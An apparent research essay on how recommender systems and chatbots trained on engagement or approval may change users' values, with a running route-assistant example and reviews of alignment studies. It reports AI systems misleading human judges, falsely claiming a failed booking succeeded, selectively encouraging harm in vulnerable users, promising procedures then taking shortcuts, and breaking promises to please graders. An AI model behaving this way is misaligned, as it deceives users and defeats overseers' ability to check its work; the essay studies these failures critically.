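Suppose a trusting reader's engagement scores 5 for ordinary news and 6 for clickbait, but after she sees any clickbait, everything scores 3. A system with a horizon of one day chooses clickbait, because 6 is more than 5. Over ten days, ordinary news scores 50, while starting with clickbait scores at most 6 + 9 × 3 = 33. The longer horizon removes most of the problem, but the best ten-day plan still ends with clickbait after nine days of news, for a total of 51, because the reader's disillusionment comes after the ten days are over.

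YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but a longer horizon may also let a system discover slower strategies, such as getting users addicted. Developers may not know how far ahead their system effectively looks. In 2016, YouTube chose each video to maximise the predicted watch time of the whole session, which looks like a one-step choice. But Carroll and colleagues show that if developers keep retraining such a prediction model on the sessions that result from its predictions, the system can, under idealised conditions, end up with the same policy as one that plans ahead.

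### When the reward is the user's acceptance

An assistant that explains its advice can get a user to accept it by changing either the advice or the user. Suppose Maya makes the scenic trip every week, and the developers give the assistant 1 point whenever she accepts its recommendation. The assistant earns the point if it recommends the coast road, which she wants, or if it recommends the motorway with an explanation that convinces her.

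Correcting the recommendation may also be harder, because the assistant has to find out how much Maya cares about scenery and may get this wrong. If its corrected recommendations suit her on 80% of trips and its explanations convince her on 90%, training will favour the explanations.

Training favors changing the user's mind even more if the developers keep part of the old objective. Say they deduct 0.01 points for each minute by which the accepted road is worse according to the assistant's original weights. The coast road is 19 minutes worse, so recommending it earns 0.81 points. Explaining the case for the motorway now earns more on average if it convinces her more than 81% of the time.

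The assistant gets the same reward whether Maya accepts because of a landslip or because she has stopped caring about the view. Over many trips, though, lowering the weight she puts on scenery earns more, because it still affects her choices after the landslip has been cleared. Suppose the remark about serious people annoys her into rejecting the first recommendation but permanently lowers that weight. After n trips, the assistant has n − 1 points, compared with 0.81n for always recommending the coast road. Changing her preference gives the higher total from the sixth trip onward (5 points against 4.86 at that trip). The long-run difference of 0.19 points per trip is the gap that the theorem requires.

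### Language models trained on human approval

Chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People, usually paid raters, compare pairs of responses, judging one turn of conversation at a time. A reward model learns to predict which response they will prefer, and training adjusts the chatbot to score well on that model. As Carroll and colleagues note, the direct incentive is then to influence the rater, who may never be the user. But the rater judges a response after reading it, so a response that changes her mind in its favor immediately gets a better rating.

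Even a slight bias in her verdicts can have a large effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the standard method and defines sycophancy as endorsing a user's false belief when the prompt reveals it. In that method, the best policy gives response y to prompt x with a probability proportional to

π_base(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β)

Here π_base is the model before this training, r is the learned reward, and β sets the penalty for moving away from π_base. Suppose a model corrects a user's mistake 80% of the time and endorses it 20% of the time, and raters prefer the endorsement in 60% of comparisons. In the usual reward model, the endorsement then scores ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the correction. At the optimum with β = 0.1, the odds of endorsing the mistake rise about 58-fold, from 1:4 to about 14:1, so the model would endorse it 94% of the time. Real training may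 stop well short of this optimum, but it pushes the model in that direction.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then paid people to judge whether the output was correct. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

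| Training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong output judged correct, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers: model of careful human judgements | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Answers: model of chatbot users' preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs: passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained models became better at defending wrong answers, using invented or selectively quoted evidence and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read and passed the tests judges wrote. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, and those models misled judges far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than training in general.

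People may also penalise a system for correcting them. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 novices solved problems with a more sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. When the less sycophantic chatbot told one participant that their theory about a coding problem was wrong, the participant ignored its suggested fix and later rated the chatbot as unreliable. Training on that rating would have discouraged a valid correction. This is one person's rating, but only 7 of the 24 participants noticed a difference between the chatbots and described it in terms related to sycophancy. Some participants blamed their own prompts for the worse help they received.

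A chatbot can also change users by agreeing with them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a user who suspects that a chatbot is choosing its responses to please her and tries to estimate how often it does so. She can still spiral into a false belief. Moderate flattery can be more dangerous than heavy flattery, because she soon notices heavy flattery and becomes sceptical. The simulation doesn't model changes in what she values.

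### Training on users' own ratings

Developers can also train a model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so that its reward depends more directly on how the person receiving the advice reacts. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by repeatedly retraining an 8-billion-parameter model on ratings from simulated users.

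In one setting, the model had to book a trip with a tool that failed, and users tended to give poor ratings if it mentioned the error. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking if they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This resembles reconciliation in the wrong direction, since the system asked the user to reconsider because of its own failure.

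In another setting, simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues call this setting unrealistic because users who took the harmful action had a good experience and then gave better ratings.

In a third experiment, only 2% of the simulated users in therapy-like conversations gave high ratings for encouraging harmful desires. The model learned to recognise these users from their background details and encouraged harmful desires only in them. It behaved properly with the rest, so a developer who checked a few ordinary conversations would probably have missed the problem.

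A system can also earn approval by promising a correction it doesn't make. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) asked six models to open files one at a time, and under default conditions none of them did. One model, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions and then took a shortcut every time. Nine people who read only the text of sessions identified none of the 15 in which a model had complied. Shin blames training that scores what models write and ignores what they do, although the evidence for this is indirect. A route assistant could similarly tell Maya that it now gives more weight to scenery, and she would have to check its later recommendations to know whether it did.

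### Learning what the grader wants

All these systems could have picked up habits that happen to earn approval. A more capable model might instead work out what its grader wants and aim for that. These two kinds of model are hard to tell apart. As long as the grader and the developers want the same thing, a model that pleases its grader also looks the same as one that does what its developers intend.

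In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on invented documents to change what each believed. One copy's documents said that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If both copies follow the grader, the model can't simply be inferring that everyone wants what the grader wants.

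The researchers applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish the job only by using that tool.

| Promises broken | Grader wants the task done, leaders want honesty | Grader wants honesty, leaders want the task done |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
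| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and the researchers found a similar pattern in a task about falsifying reports. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader on trivial matters such as quotation mark style. Their behavior changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and developers, which suggests that the models weren't just becoming more responsive to everything they had read. However, the trend was weaker in some tests, and these were unreleased versions of one model.

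The graders here were automated programs that score code. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might think about graders in coding tasks but rely on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat, so applying their result to an assistant that people rate is an extrapolation. If it holds, the assistant would concede a point or argue back depending on which it expects the rater to reward, whatever the user needs.

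### From misled raters to changed values

Wen and colleagues provide good evidence that training on flawed approval can make a model better at misleading real people. But the judges in their study were mistaken about facts, and nothing suggests that the models changed what the judges cared about. The judges earned more for correct verdicts, so they presumably wanted the right answer throughout. Williams and colleagues found that a model can learn to steer users' choices, but the users were simulated and had no values to measure afterwards. Højmark and colleagues did not test human raters.

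The claim that approval training leads systems to change people's values is thus an inference from theory. It is a reasonable one, since Teng and colleagues' experiment suggests that chatbots can shift moral judgements when researchers instruct them to, and training tends to reinforce whatever raises the reward. But training reinforces changing someone's values only if the change raises the reward measured during training. If a paid rater sees one response and never returns, changing what she will want next month doesn't raise the chatbot's reward. The chatbot could raise it only by changing her standards while she reads, for example by persuading her that a blunt answer is a sign of respect just before giving one.

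The inference is stronger for systems whose developers train on weeks of engagement, or repeatedly retrain on ratings from the same users. In these systems, a user whose values have shifted keeps supplying the reward, as Bob does. Researchers could test the inference by adapting the proposed experiment on drivers. They would train one route assistant on the drivers' ratings and another on how well its routes fit the drivers' original weights.

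## Which side should give way

An AI system can change what its user wants without wronging her. Parents and teachers often change what people want, and some users ask an AI system to do the same. Whether the change is a fault depends on whether the user or the system should have given way. One answer is that users should give way on facts, while systems should give way on the user's final values and the weights she puts on them.

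### The case for a one-way rule

The argument has four steps:

1. A route assistant has no authority of its own over Maya. Its advice deserves her attention because it helps her get what she wants.
2. A recommendation is therefore mistaken if, given the true facts about the roads, another road would serve her ends better.
3. An explanation that changes her ends to suit the assistant's objective also changes the standard for judging the recommendation, so a mistaken recommendation can begin to pass.
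4. Maya then can't find the mistake by asking whether the assistant gives her what she wants.

If this is right, an explanation may correct Maya's facts, but a difference over ends is a reason to change the assistant.

If the remark about serious people lowers Maya's weight on scenery to 0.2, the motorway goes from one minute worse than the coast road to 19 minutes better by her own reckoning, although neither the roads nor the assistant has improved. If the developers then ask how well the assistant suits her, she will say "perfectly", and they will have no reason to look at its weights.

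A false claim about the road also does harm, but it doesn't change what Maya wants, which is the standard she judges the assistant by. If the assistant wrongly tells her that the coast road is blocked, she may see cars coming off it at the junction. She will then know that the assistant has failed her, because she still wants the view.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well. But its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging good habits. Alice goes on eating badly and is truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified at the start if she had known this would happen.

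The fourth step is too strong if it means that all evidence of the mistake disappears. Maya's old trips are still on record, and a friend may remember how much she used to love the coast. But anyone who relies on that evidence has to explain why the weight she used to give the coast should count for more than the weight she gives it now, and Maya will now disagree.

### Why the user must sometimes move on facts

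A system can't avoid the problem by deferring to its user about everything. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) proved in *Expectation Alignment* that a user with false beliefs may be unable to give a system any objective that she would accept and that would also get her what she wants.

Their example has a robot, two switches and a supervisor. One switch takes the robot to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and the robot can't act again after it arrives. The supervisor wants it to end up safe, but she thinks the safe switch is on the left when it is on the right.

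She accepts a reward function if she believes that every policy the robot might choose under it would meet her expectations. The function is misspecified if any policy that is optimal for the robot would actually break one of those expectations. Rewards in this framework attach to actions, so she can only reward pressing one switch or the other.

| Reward for left, right | What the supervisor expects | What the robot's best policy does |
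|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | Safe | Ends up unsafe |
| 0, 1 | Unsafe | Ends up safe |
| Equal | Could be either | Could be either |

Only a reward that favours the right-hand switch guarantees the outcome she wants, but she would reject that reward as dangerous. The theorem proves that such cases exist but doesn't show that they are typical. If she could reward reaching the safe state, whichever switch led there, one reward function would work under both sets of beliefs.

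The supervisor's goal stays the same throughout. She can achieve it by learning which switch is which, and she will then happily reward the right-hand one. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's alternative, the robot works out the expectations behind her reward function, asks questions where it is unsure, and recognises when it can't meet them. Expectations carry over from her model to the robot's even when the reward function doesn't. But if she sees the robot reach for the switch she thinks is dangerous, she will probably stop it, so she may need the explanation anyway.

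*Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) describes a household case in which each side has something to learn. A user asks a robot for a cup of tea. The nearest leaves, at the bottom of the cupboard, are poor, and the user wants good ones but hasn't said so. The user also suggests fetching a ladder and climbing it to take the good leaves from the top, but the robot can't climb ladders.

The plan is still informative. If the robot simulates it in the user's model, it gets a state where there is tea, the leaves are good and the robot has used a ladder. The user's real goal must be among these facts, so the robot can ask about them. It learns that the leaves matter and the ladder doesn't, and it can look for another way to reach the leaves. Asking "Is tea all you want?" would work less well, because people leave out whatever they can't imagine going wrong, such as the requirement that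 tea contain water.

In both examples, the robot is right about the facts. If the user is the one who saw the barriers on the bridge this morning, the system should give way. The rule favours whichever side has the better evidence on factual questions, but always favours the user on questions about ends.

### Objections to leaving ends alone

People learn what to value from one another. If a friend takes Maya birdwatching, she may come to care much more about the coast, and it would be odd to call that harm. When Sharma and colleagues looked for distorted value judgements in conversations with Claude, they excluded genuine moral learning, in which a user thinks an idea over and feels that the new view represents her values. They also excluded conversations that helped users put values they already held into words.

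The one-way rule can allow for this, because its third step concerns changes that suit the system's objective. If a chatbot sets out the arguments about eating meat and receives the same reward whatever the user decides, no answer suits its objective better than another. But the user's feeling that a new value is truly hers can't settle whether she learned it or the system imposed it, because Alice might feel the same way about her new diet.

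Another objection is that a system anchored to present values may preserve bad ones. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, developers learn what a user named Charlie wants from a therapy chatbot, then train it to score well by that standard over many conversations. If he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them. Asking him again from time to time what he wants may not help, since the chatbot may have kept his views from changing.

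Defenders of the rule can reply that it restricts what the system does to Charlie but doesn't require the system to keep him from changing. If he begins to doubt his old habits, the chatbot should adapt. But this only partly answers the objection. Kanwal and Tran point out that non-intervention is a poor standard when someone's existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence. If a gambler also wants to stop, an assistant can support that wish without giving him a new one. But if he doesn't want to stop, defenders of the rule have to accept that the assistant will leave him gambling.

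Some users ask a system to change them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of someone who asks a recommendation system to influence them to learn more mathematics. The change is one of the user's own goals, so a system that brings it about is doing what it should.

Requests of this kind can conflict with later ones. Alice has told her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but one evening she tells it to forget that and order a burger. Both instructions express something she wants, so the one-way rule doesn't determine which one the assistant should follow. The rule does forbid the assistant from ending the conflict by talking her out of her worries in order to raise her satisfaction score. A sensible assistant would have asked her at the start how she wanted to be able to cancel the arrangement, for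 example with a day's notice.

The most damaging objection to the first step is that some ends harm other people. Suppose Maya wants to save two minutes by speeding past a school. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on those standards. If they are right, the assistant's authority doesn't come only from Maya's ends.

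That seems right, but it changes the argument's starting point more than its conclusion. The assistant can refuse to plan the route past the school and tell Maya why. It doesn't have to make her want something else, and she can challenge an open refusal. The people who live near the school also need to be able to find the system at fault, so it shouldn't try to persuade them that traffic is nothing to worry about.

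### The case for change in both directions

Many researchers think that treating alignment only as fitting AI to people leaves out half of the process. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 400 papers and proposes a framework with two parts. "Aligning AI to humans" covers the familiar work of building people's requirements into a system. "Aligning humans to AI" covers how people adjust their thinking and behaviour, and is meant to help them understand, criticise, work with and adapt to AI.

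Shen and colleagues' strongest argument is that people have to learn about AI to correct it, because someone who doesn't understand a system can't tell when it is going wrong. They also object that most alignment research treats people's objectives as static. These may change over years of using AI, so a system that suits its user at first may suit her badly later. Shen and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, similarly want people to engage critically with AI systems as well as evolve alongside them.

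The one-way rule is compatible with most of this. When Maya learns that her assistant counts a scenery point as twelve seconds, she adjusts to it in the useful sense and is better able to object. But the word "adapt" is a problem because it could mean either learning how to use the assistant or learning to want less scenery.

Kanwal and Tran challenge the rule more deeply. If people form their preferences partly through interaction, there may be no finished set of goals for a system to defer to. Any interface makes some actions easier than others, and over time this affects what people want. Removing a system also has effects. In a randomised study that Kanwal and Tran cite, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American midterm elections followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. Schools and public health campaigns shape preferences on purpose. Kanwal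 and Tran conclude that developers should govern a system's influence, since they can't eliminate it.

Others have reached similar views. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) argues that preferences emerge through interaction and that alignment should mean more than satisfying them. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviews 172 articles and defines value alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents.

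Mutual adaptation also has some experimental support. In *Co-Alignment* (2025), letting task partners adapt to each other made them 23% more robust in unfamiliar conditions. But the "human" partners were software stand-ins, and the gains were in how well the pair worked together, so the result is relevant to whether people should learn a system's methods, not whether they should adopt its goals.

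To govern influence, Kanwal and Tran propose five constraints. A system should:

- avoid setting a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values against one another;
- lead to outcomes that the person endorses when she looks back;
- keep its effect on her preferences within limits;
- avoid making the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate;
- preserve her options when it is unsure what she wants.

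Looking back offers little protection by itself, since Alice endorses her diet when she looks back. The limit on influence is meant to catch such cases. It caps the gap between the person's expected preferences and what they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention, both at any one time and in total.

Suppose Maya's weight on scenery would have stayed at 1, but the assistant lowers it to 0.95 and keeps it there for ten trips. The gap is 0.05 each time, or 0.5 in total. If the developers allow a gap of 0.1 at any one time and 0.6 overall, the assistant is within both limits. But when the risk of a landslip is 10%, Maya takes the motorway whenever her weight on scenery is below 0.96, so she takes it on all ten trips.

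The same limits would block a large change that Maya had asked for, unless the developers chose a different baseline. Kanwal and Tran allow for other baselines, and suggest comparing an educational system's effects with a human tutor's. Limiting the size of a change is useful when nobody knows what caused it, but developers still need to ask whose purpose the change serves. Kanwal and Tran's framework assumes that the system optimizes for an estimate of the user's well-being, but a company's route app may optimize for something else.

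A rule against all influence would be impossible to follow. Under the defensible version of the one-way rule, developers would not reward a system for shifting its users' goals towards its own objective, and they would correct the system if it did so anyway.

### Eight ways to judge a changing user

A developer who accepts that users change still has to decide which version of the user should judge the system. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives.

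| Objective | Whose wants count | What it permits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Any change that brings enough satisfaction later | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Any change she ends up approving of | Ignores everything she objected to earlier |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Whatever serves her first wishes | Can lock those wishes in or make her later self miserable |
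| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had at each moment without the system | Influence that her uninfluenced self would favour | Can't aim for better wants than she would have developed alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if they develop as they would have without the system | Help that leaves her development alone | Rules out good influence and often leaves only inaction |
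| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Anything that pays off at once | Still rewards clickbait, and plans poorly |
| Privileged reward | One chosen set, such as what she would want if fully informed | Influence that this set favours | Someone has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | Only plans that none of them ranks below inaction | May permit nothing but inaction |

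Judging by the person's initial wants can fail, though it looks closest to the one-way rule because it seems to give the system no reason to change those wants. Carroll and colleagues show why with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their version, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't doing anything about it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but once he became a poet, he would hate the life.

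If the assistant is judged by Derek's initial wants, it should get him to write poetry and keep him writing, even though he rates every further step at −10 once he has started. This objective was supposed to protect his original wants, but the best way to satisfy them is to put him in a position where he no longer has them. Judging by natural shifts leads to the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition if left alone and never discovered that he disliked poetry.

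The one-way rule handles this case better if the system keeps track of what Derek wants. The assistant may tell him, as a factual prediction, that he will probably be unhappy as a poet. If he still wants to try, it can help him. When he changes his mind, it should stop helping, because its copy of his ends is now out of date. The assistant doesn't have to decide whether poetry is worth being unhappy for.

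ParetoUD takes the most cautious approach. A plan π is "unambiguously desirable" if, for every state of mind θ that the person could reach,

expected reward of π, judged by θ ≥ expected reward of inaction, judged by θ

Among the plans that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved by one standard without becoming worse by another. Doing nothing always passes, because it is as good as itself.

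Inaction may also be the only plan that passes the test. The uninfluenced Bob objects to all conspiracy content, so any plan that shows him some fails, however much the influenced Bob would love it. Kanwal and Tran object that a test like this would often recommend inaction in practice. Carroll and colleagues accept that it is conservative, and suggest that if only inaction passes, developers should consider whether to build the system at all.

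For Maya, the test is more useful. Suppose her weight on scenery could end up anywhere from 0.2 to 1, and that she will take the coast road if the assistant stays silent. If the risk of a landslip really is 50%, reporting it sends her to the motorway. The report passes the test because the motorway is better at every weight in that range, by 15 minutes at a weight of 1 and by 35 minutes at 0.2. The remark about serious people, made when the risk is 10%, also sends her to the motorway, but it fails because at a weight of 1 the motorway is a minute worse than the coast road. So the test, like the one-way rule, lets the assistant correct her facts but not lower her weight on scenery.

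The test gives a less welcome answer for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she has some energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Her case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's, so the nudge fails the test too. However, many people would let the trainer nudge Diana but not let the system influence Bob.

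Carroll and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to identify the right answer from this structure alone. Any formula that uses only the states, actions and rewards must treat Bob and Diana alike. To tell them apart, a developer needs other information, such as whether Diana installed the trainer because she wanted someone to get her off the couch.

### Conditions on how a system may influence someone

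Accounts of manipulation supply some of what is missing, because they cover how an influence works and what it is for. Carroll, Chan and colleagues organise these accounts around four questions.

A system has an incentive to change a person if doing so would raise its reward in training. Developers can check for this by drawing a causal diagram and looking for a path from the system's action, through the person's state of mind, to the reward. An incentive doesn't prove manipulation, because the system may never have learned to act on it. A system could also manipulate someone by chance, without any incentive.

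An AI system acts with intent if its behaviour makes sense as the result of reasoning or planning about how influencing someone serves some objective, even if it doesn't have a mind like a person's. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) explains that intent distinguishes a systematic pattern from an accident. But researchers don't agree on how to measure intent, and developers can't easily read a language model's plans from its internal workings.

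Carroll, Chan and colleagues think manipulation probably requires some covertness. A person who knows about the influence is being persuaded if she meaningfully agrees to it and coerced if she doesn't. Testing for covertness is awkward because asking people whether they noticed an influence may prompt them to say yes.

Deciding whether an influence does harm requires a value judgment. Changing the default on an organ donation form may save lives, but it works partly because people can't be bothered to change it back. Some researchers avoid this judgment by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but that standard would include software that chooses the order of a student's mathematics exercises.

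In a dispute between a user and a system, the most important question is whether the system's objective is hidden from the user. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective that is hidden from them. Maya heard the whole remark about serious people, but she didn't know that the assistant gave scenery a fifth of the weight she did, or that it would score better if she accepted its figure.

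Openness about the objective is still not enough. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned people about a biased writing assistant, but those people's attitudes shifted anyway. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, but one that sometimes backfires. It is also not enough for every statement to be true. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about recent crashes. The assistant did much the same when it mentioned the roadworks on the coast road but not the new viewpoint.

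Work on legitimate value change looks at the whole process by which someone comes to want something new. Nora Ammann (2023) begins a series of essays on the subject with *Premise one*, which claims that human values are malleable. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. A system that froze Maya's tastes would also fail this standard.

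A plausible test of legitimacy is how far the person directs the process and whether she can slow, stop or reverse it. Suppose Maya suspects she is missing something about the hill country inland. She asks the assistant for one hill route a month, and after a year she prefers the hills to the sea. That seems fine, even though the assistant helped change her final values. It would be different if the assistant had moved hill routes up the list for a year because a hotel chain was paying for the traffic. If the list had drifted towards hill routes because other drivers liked the hills, the case would fall somewhere in between.

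This test can distinguish Diana's case from Bob's without deciding whether exercise is better than conspiracy theories. Diana is directing the change if she set up the trainer and can switch it off, but Bob objected from the start. The test also suggests a more precise one-way rule. A system may help change its user's ends if she asked it to before it began influencing her, knows what the system would gain, and can stop it. Otherwise, a disagreement over ends is a reason to correct the system.

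The last condition is the weak point, because a process that changes what someone wants can also remove her wish to stop it. Alice could have told her assistant at any time to go back to her original instructions, but by the end she didn't want to. Besides the freedom to stop, people like her need a safeguard the system can't change, such as a record of their original instructions and someone else who will hold the system to them.

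## Designs that keep the system open to correction

A user can hold a system to her original instructions only if she can see where it departs from them. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) propose that a system should explain its reward function (what it is trying to maximise) to the person it is learning from. If she can see what it has misunderstood about what she wants, she can teach it faster. The route assistant would tell Maya that it values a scenery point at twelve seconds, and she would answer that it should be a minute.

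### Stating the objective

Most objectives have more parts than Maya's. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) compared ways of explaining rewards with different numbers of features to people. As the number of features grew, participants understood less and reported a higher workload. Stating the reward directly worked well at every level of complexity, although giving all or nearly all of the information also raised workload. Describing the reward more coarsely was the next best approach, and it reduced workload when the reward was complex.

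A coarse description of the assistant's weights can hide a difference that changes its recommendation. "I give some weight to scenery" would be true at a weight of 0.9 or 1, but at a 10% risk of a landslip, the assistant would recommend the motorway at 0.9 and the coast road at 1. It would be more useful to tell Maya that the assistant would recommend the coast road only if a scenery point were worth at least 58 seconds to her. She could then ignore the rest of the formula and just judge whether a scenery point is worth that much to her.

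The assistant should ask for her figure before giving its own. If it gives its twelve seconds first, she may adopt them, especially if she has never weighed beauty against speed. The statement also has to come from the weights the software actually uses. A language model can write a plausible sentence about its priorities that has little to do with its behaviour, much as Shin's models agreed to a procedure and then didn't follow it.

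### Letting the user argue back

Maya may also dispute the assistant's reasons. *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) turns model reconciliation into a dialogue with four kinds of move. The user can query a claim, the system can support it with an argument, either side can refute the other, and either can say it understands. The dialogue ends when the user has no more questions or objections. The user doesn't have to agree with the decision, and the system doesn't need to know the user's beliefs in advance.

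In a test, 97 people had to work out why a home robot had lost its internet connection. Those who received a single explanation scored 0.30 out of 4 on comprehension questions, while those who could question the robot scored 2.60. The single explanation probably left out much of what the questions covered, because 0.30 is a very low score for multiple-choice questions. The robot was right about its own faults, so the test didn't cover cases where the user is right and the system is wrong.

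In Vasileiou and colleagues' theory, the dialogue does not change the system. They prove that every dialogue eventually ends in success. A dialogue succeeds if the user's picture of the system's knowledge implies the decision once she has added the system's arguments and dropped whatever conflicts with them. In their worked example, the user's last objection contradicts one of the system's premises. The system has no reply, but the update deletes the objection.

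On the ferry trip, Maya could object that she saw barriers on the valley bridge that morning. The assistant would acknowledge this and the dialogue would count as a success, but the assistant's data would still list the bridge as open. The protocol needs another move, in which the system revises its model when it can't answer an objection. The assistant should check factual claims, such as the bridge closure, before revising its model, because users can be mistaken and other drivers rely on the same data. It can accept what Maya says about how much scenery matters to her without checking. The dialogues can also take a long time, averaging as many as 556 moves in simulations with the largest sets of facts.

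### Adopting the user's weights

A system can also learn how much a user values different goals from the proposals she accepts and rejects. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, tested this in a game with a human commander and three robot scouts. The scouts had to cross an unknown map while balancing saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring, and collecting resources. Only the commander knew how much each goal mattered. The scouts proposed moves, the commander accepted or rejected them, and the scouts revised their estimates of each goal's importance.

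A third of the 135 participants saw only the robot scouts' proposals, a third also saw a brief reason for each, and a third saw a full account of each proposal's benefits and drawbacks. The correlation between the scouts' ranking of the goals and the true ranking was 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with brief ones and 0.5 with full ones, although the last two did not differ significantly. The explanations led people to give more useful feedback, which changed how the scouts ranked the goals. They did not affect how much participants trusted the scouts. But the researchers had assigned the commander's values and displayed them on the screen, so the game didn't test whether explanations would change what people wanted for themselves.

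In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Shi and colleagues (2023) let people follow their own priorities. Fifty-four students searched a simulated town for gunmen. At each of 40 sites, a recommender advised them whether to wait for an armoured robot. Waiting took longer but protected their health. Every student worked with three versions of the recommender. In one experiment, these versions started with no data on people's priorities, and in the other, they started from earlier participants' priorities.

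| | Assumes the user shares its weights | Learns the user's weights but pursues its own | Adopts the user's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1), no earlier data | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Advice followed (of 40), no earlier data | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Average trust (0 to 1), earlier data | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Advice followed (of 40), earlier data | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |

Adopting the user's weights raised trust only when the recommender had started with a poor guess. Even then, the teams did not perform significantly better when judged by the students' stated priorities.

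Trust is also a poor way to detect wrong weights. In simulations from *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), a mismatch in weights destroyed trust when threats were common but had little effect on it when threats were rare. Similarly, Maya might keep trusting an assistant with the wrong weight if one road is clearly better on most of her trips.

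Maya's acceptance of advice reveals less about her than a refusal does, because people sometimes follow advice out of trust. The recommender's model of human behaviour allows for this. Suppose the route assistant initially gives equal probability to Maya's weight being 0.2 or 1. It assumes that she follows its advice on trust 60% of the time, and otherwise takes the coast road with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.2d)), where d is that road's advantage to her in minutes. The assistant recommends the motorway when the risk of a landslip is 10%. If she refuses, the probability that her weight is 1 rises from 50% to 96%. If she accepts, it falls only to 44%, compared with 32% for a learner that ignored trust.

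The assistant also needs a record of what she believed when she chose. If it doesn't record that she took the motorway because of a landslip report, it will wrongly infer that she cares less about scenery. If the remark about serious people has lowered her weight on scenery to 0.2, an adaptive assistant will correctly estimate 0.2 and detect no problem. It therefore needs a dated record of her earlier weight, and a large drop should prompt someone to find out why.

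### Evidence in place of a verdict

An assistant can also let the user weigh the options. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes that systems give evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one, an approach called evaluative AI. The assistant would tell Maya how the two roads compare on scenery, time and landslip risk, without applying its own weight on scenery.

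Tests of this approach have had mixed results. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, found that people decided more accurately and relied less on the system than when it gave a recommendation, though they were slightly more likely to wrongly disregard it. The experiment in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found that the approach did not improve people's decisions. It also takes more mental effort, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that people may prefer a simple recommendation. The effort may be worthwhile for a doctor with time to think, but probably not for a driver approaching a junction.

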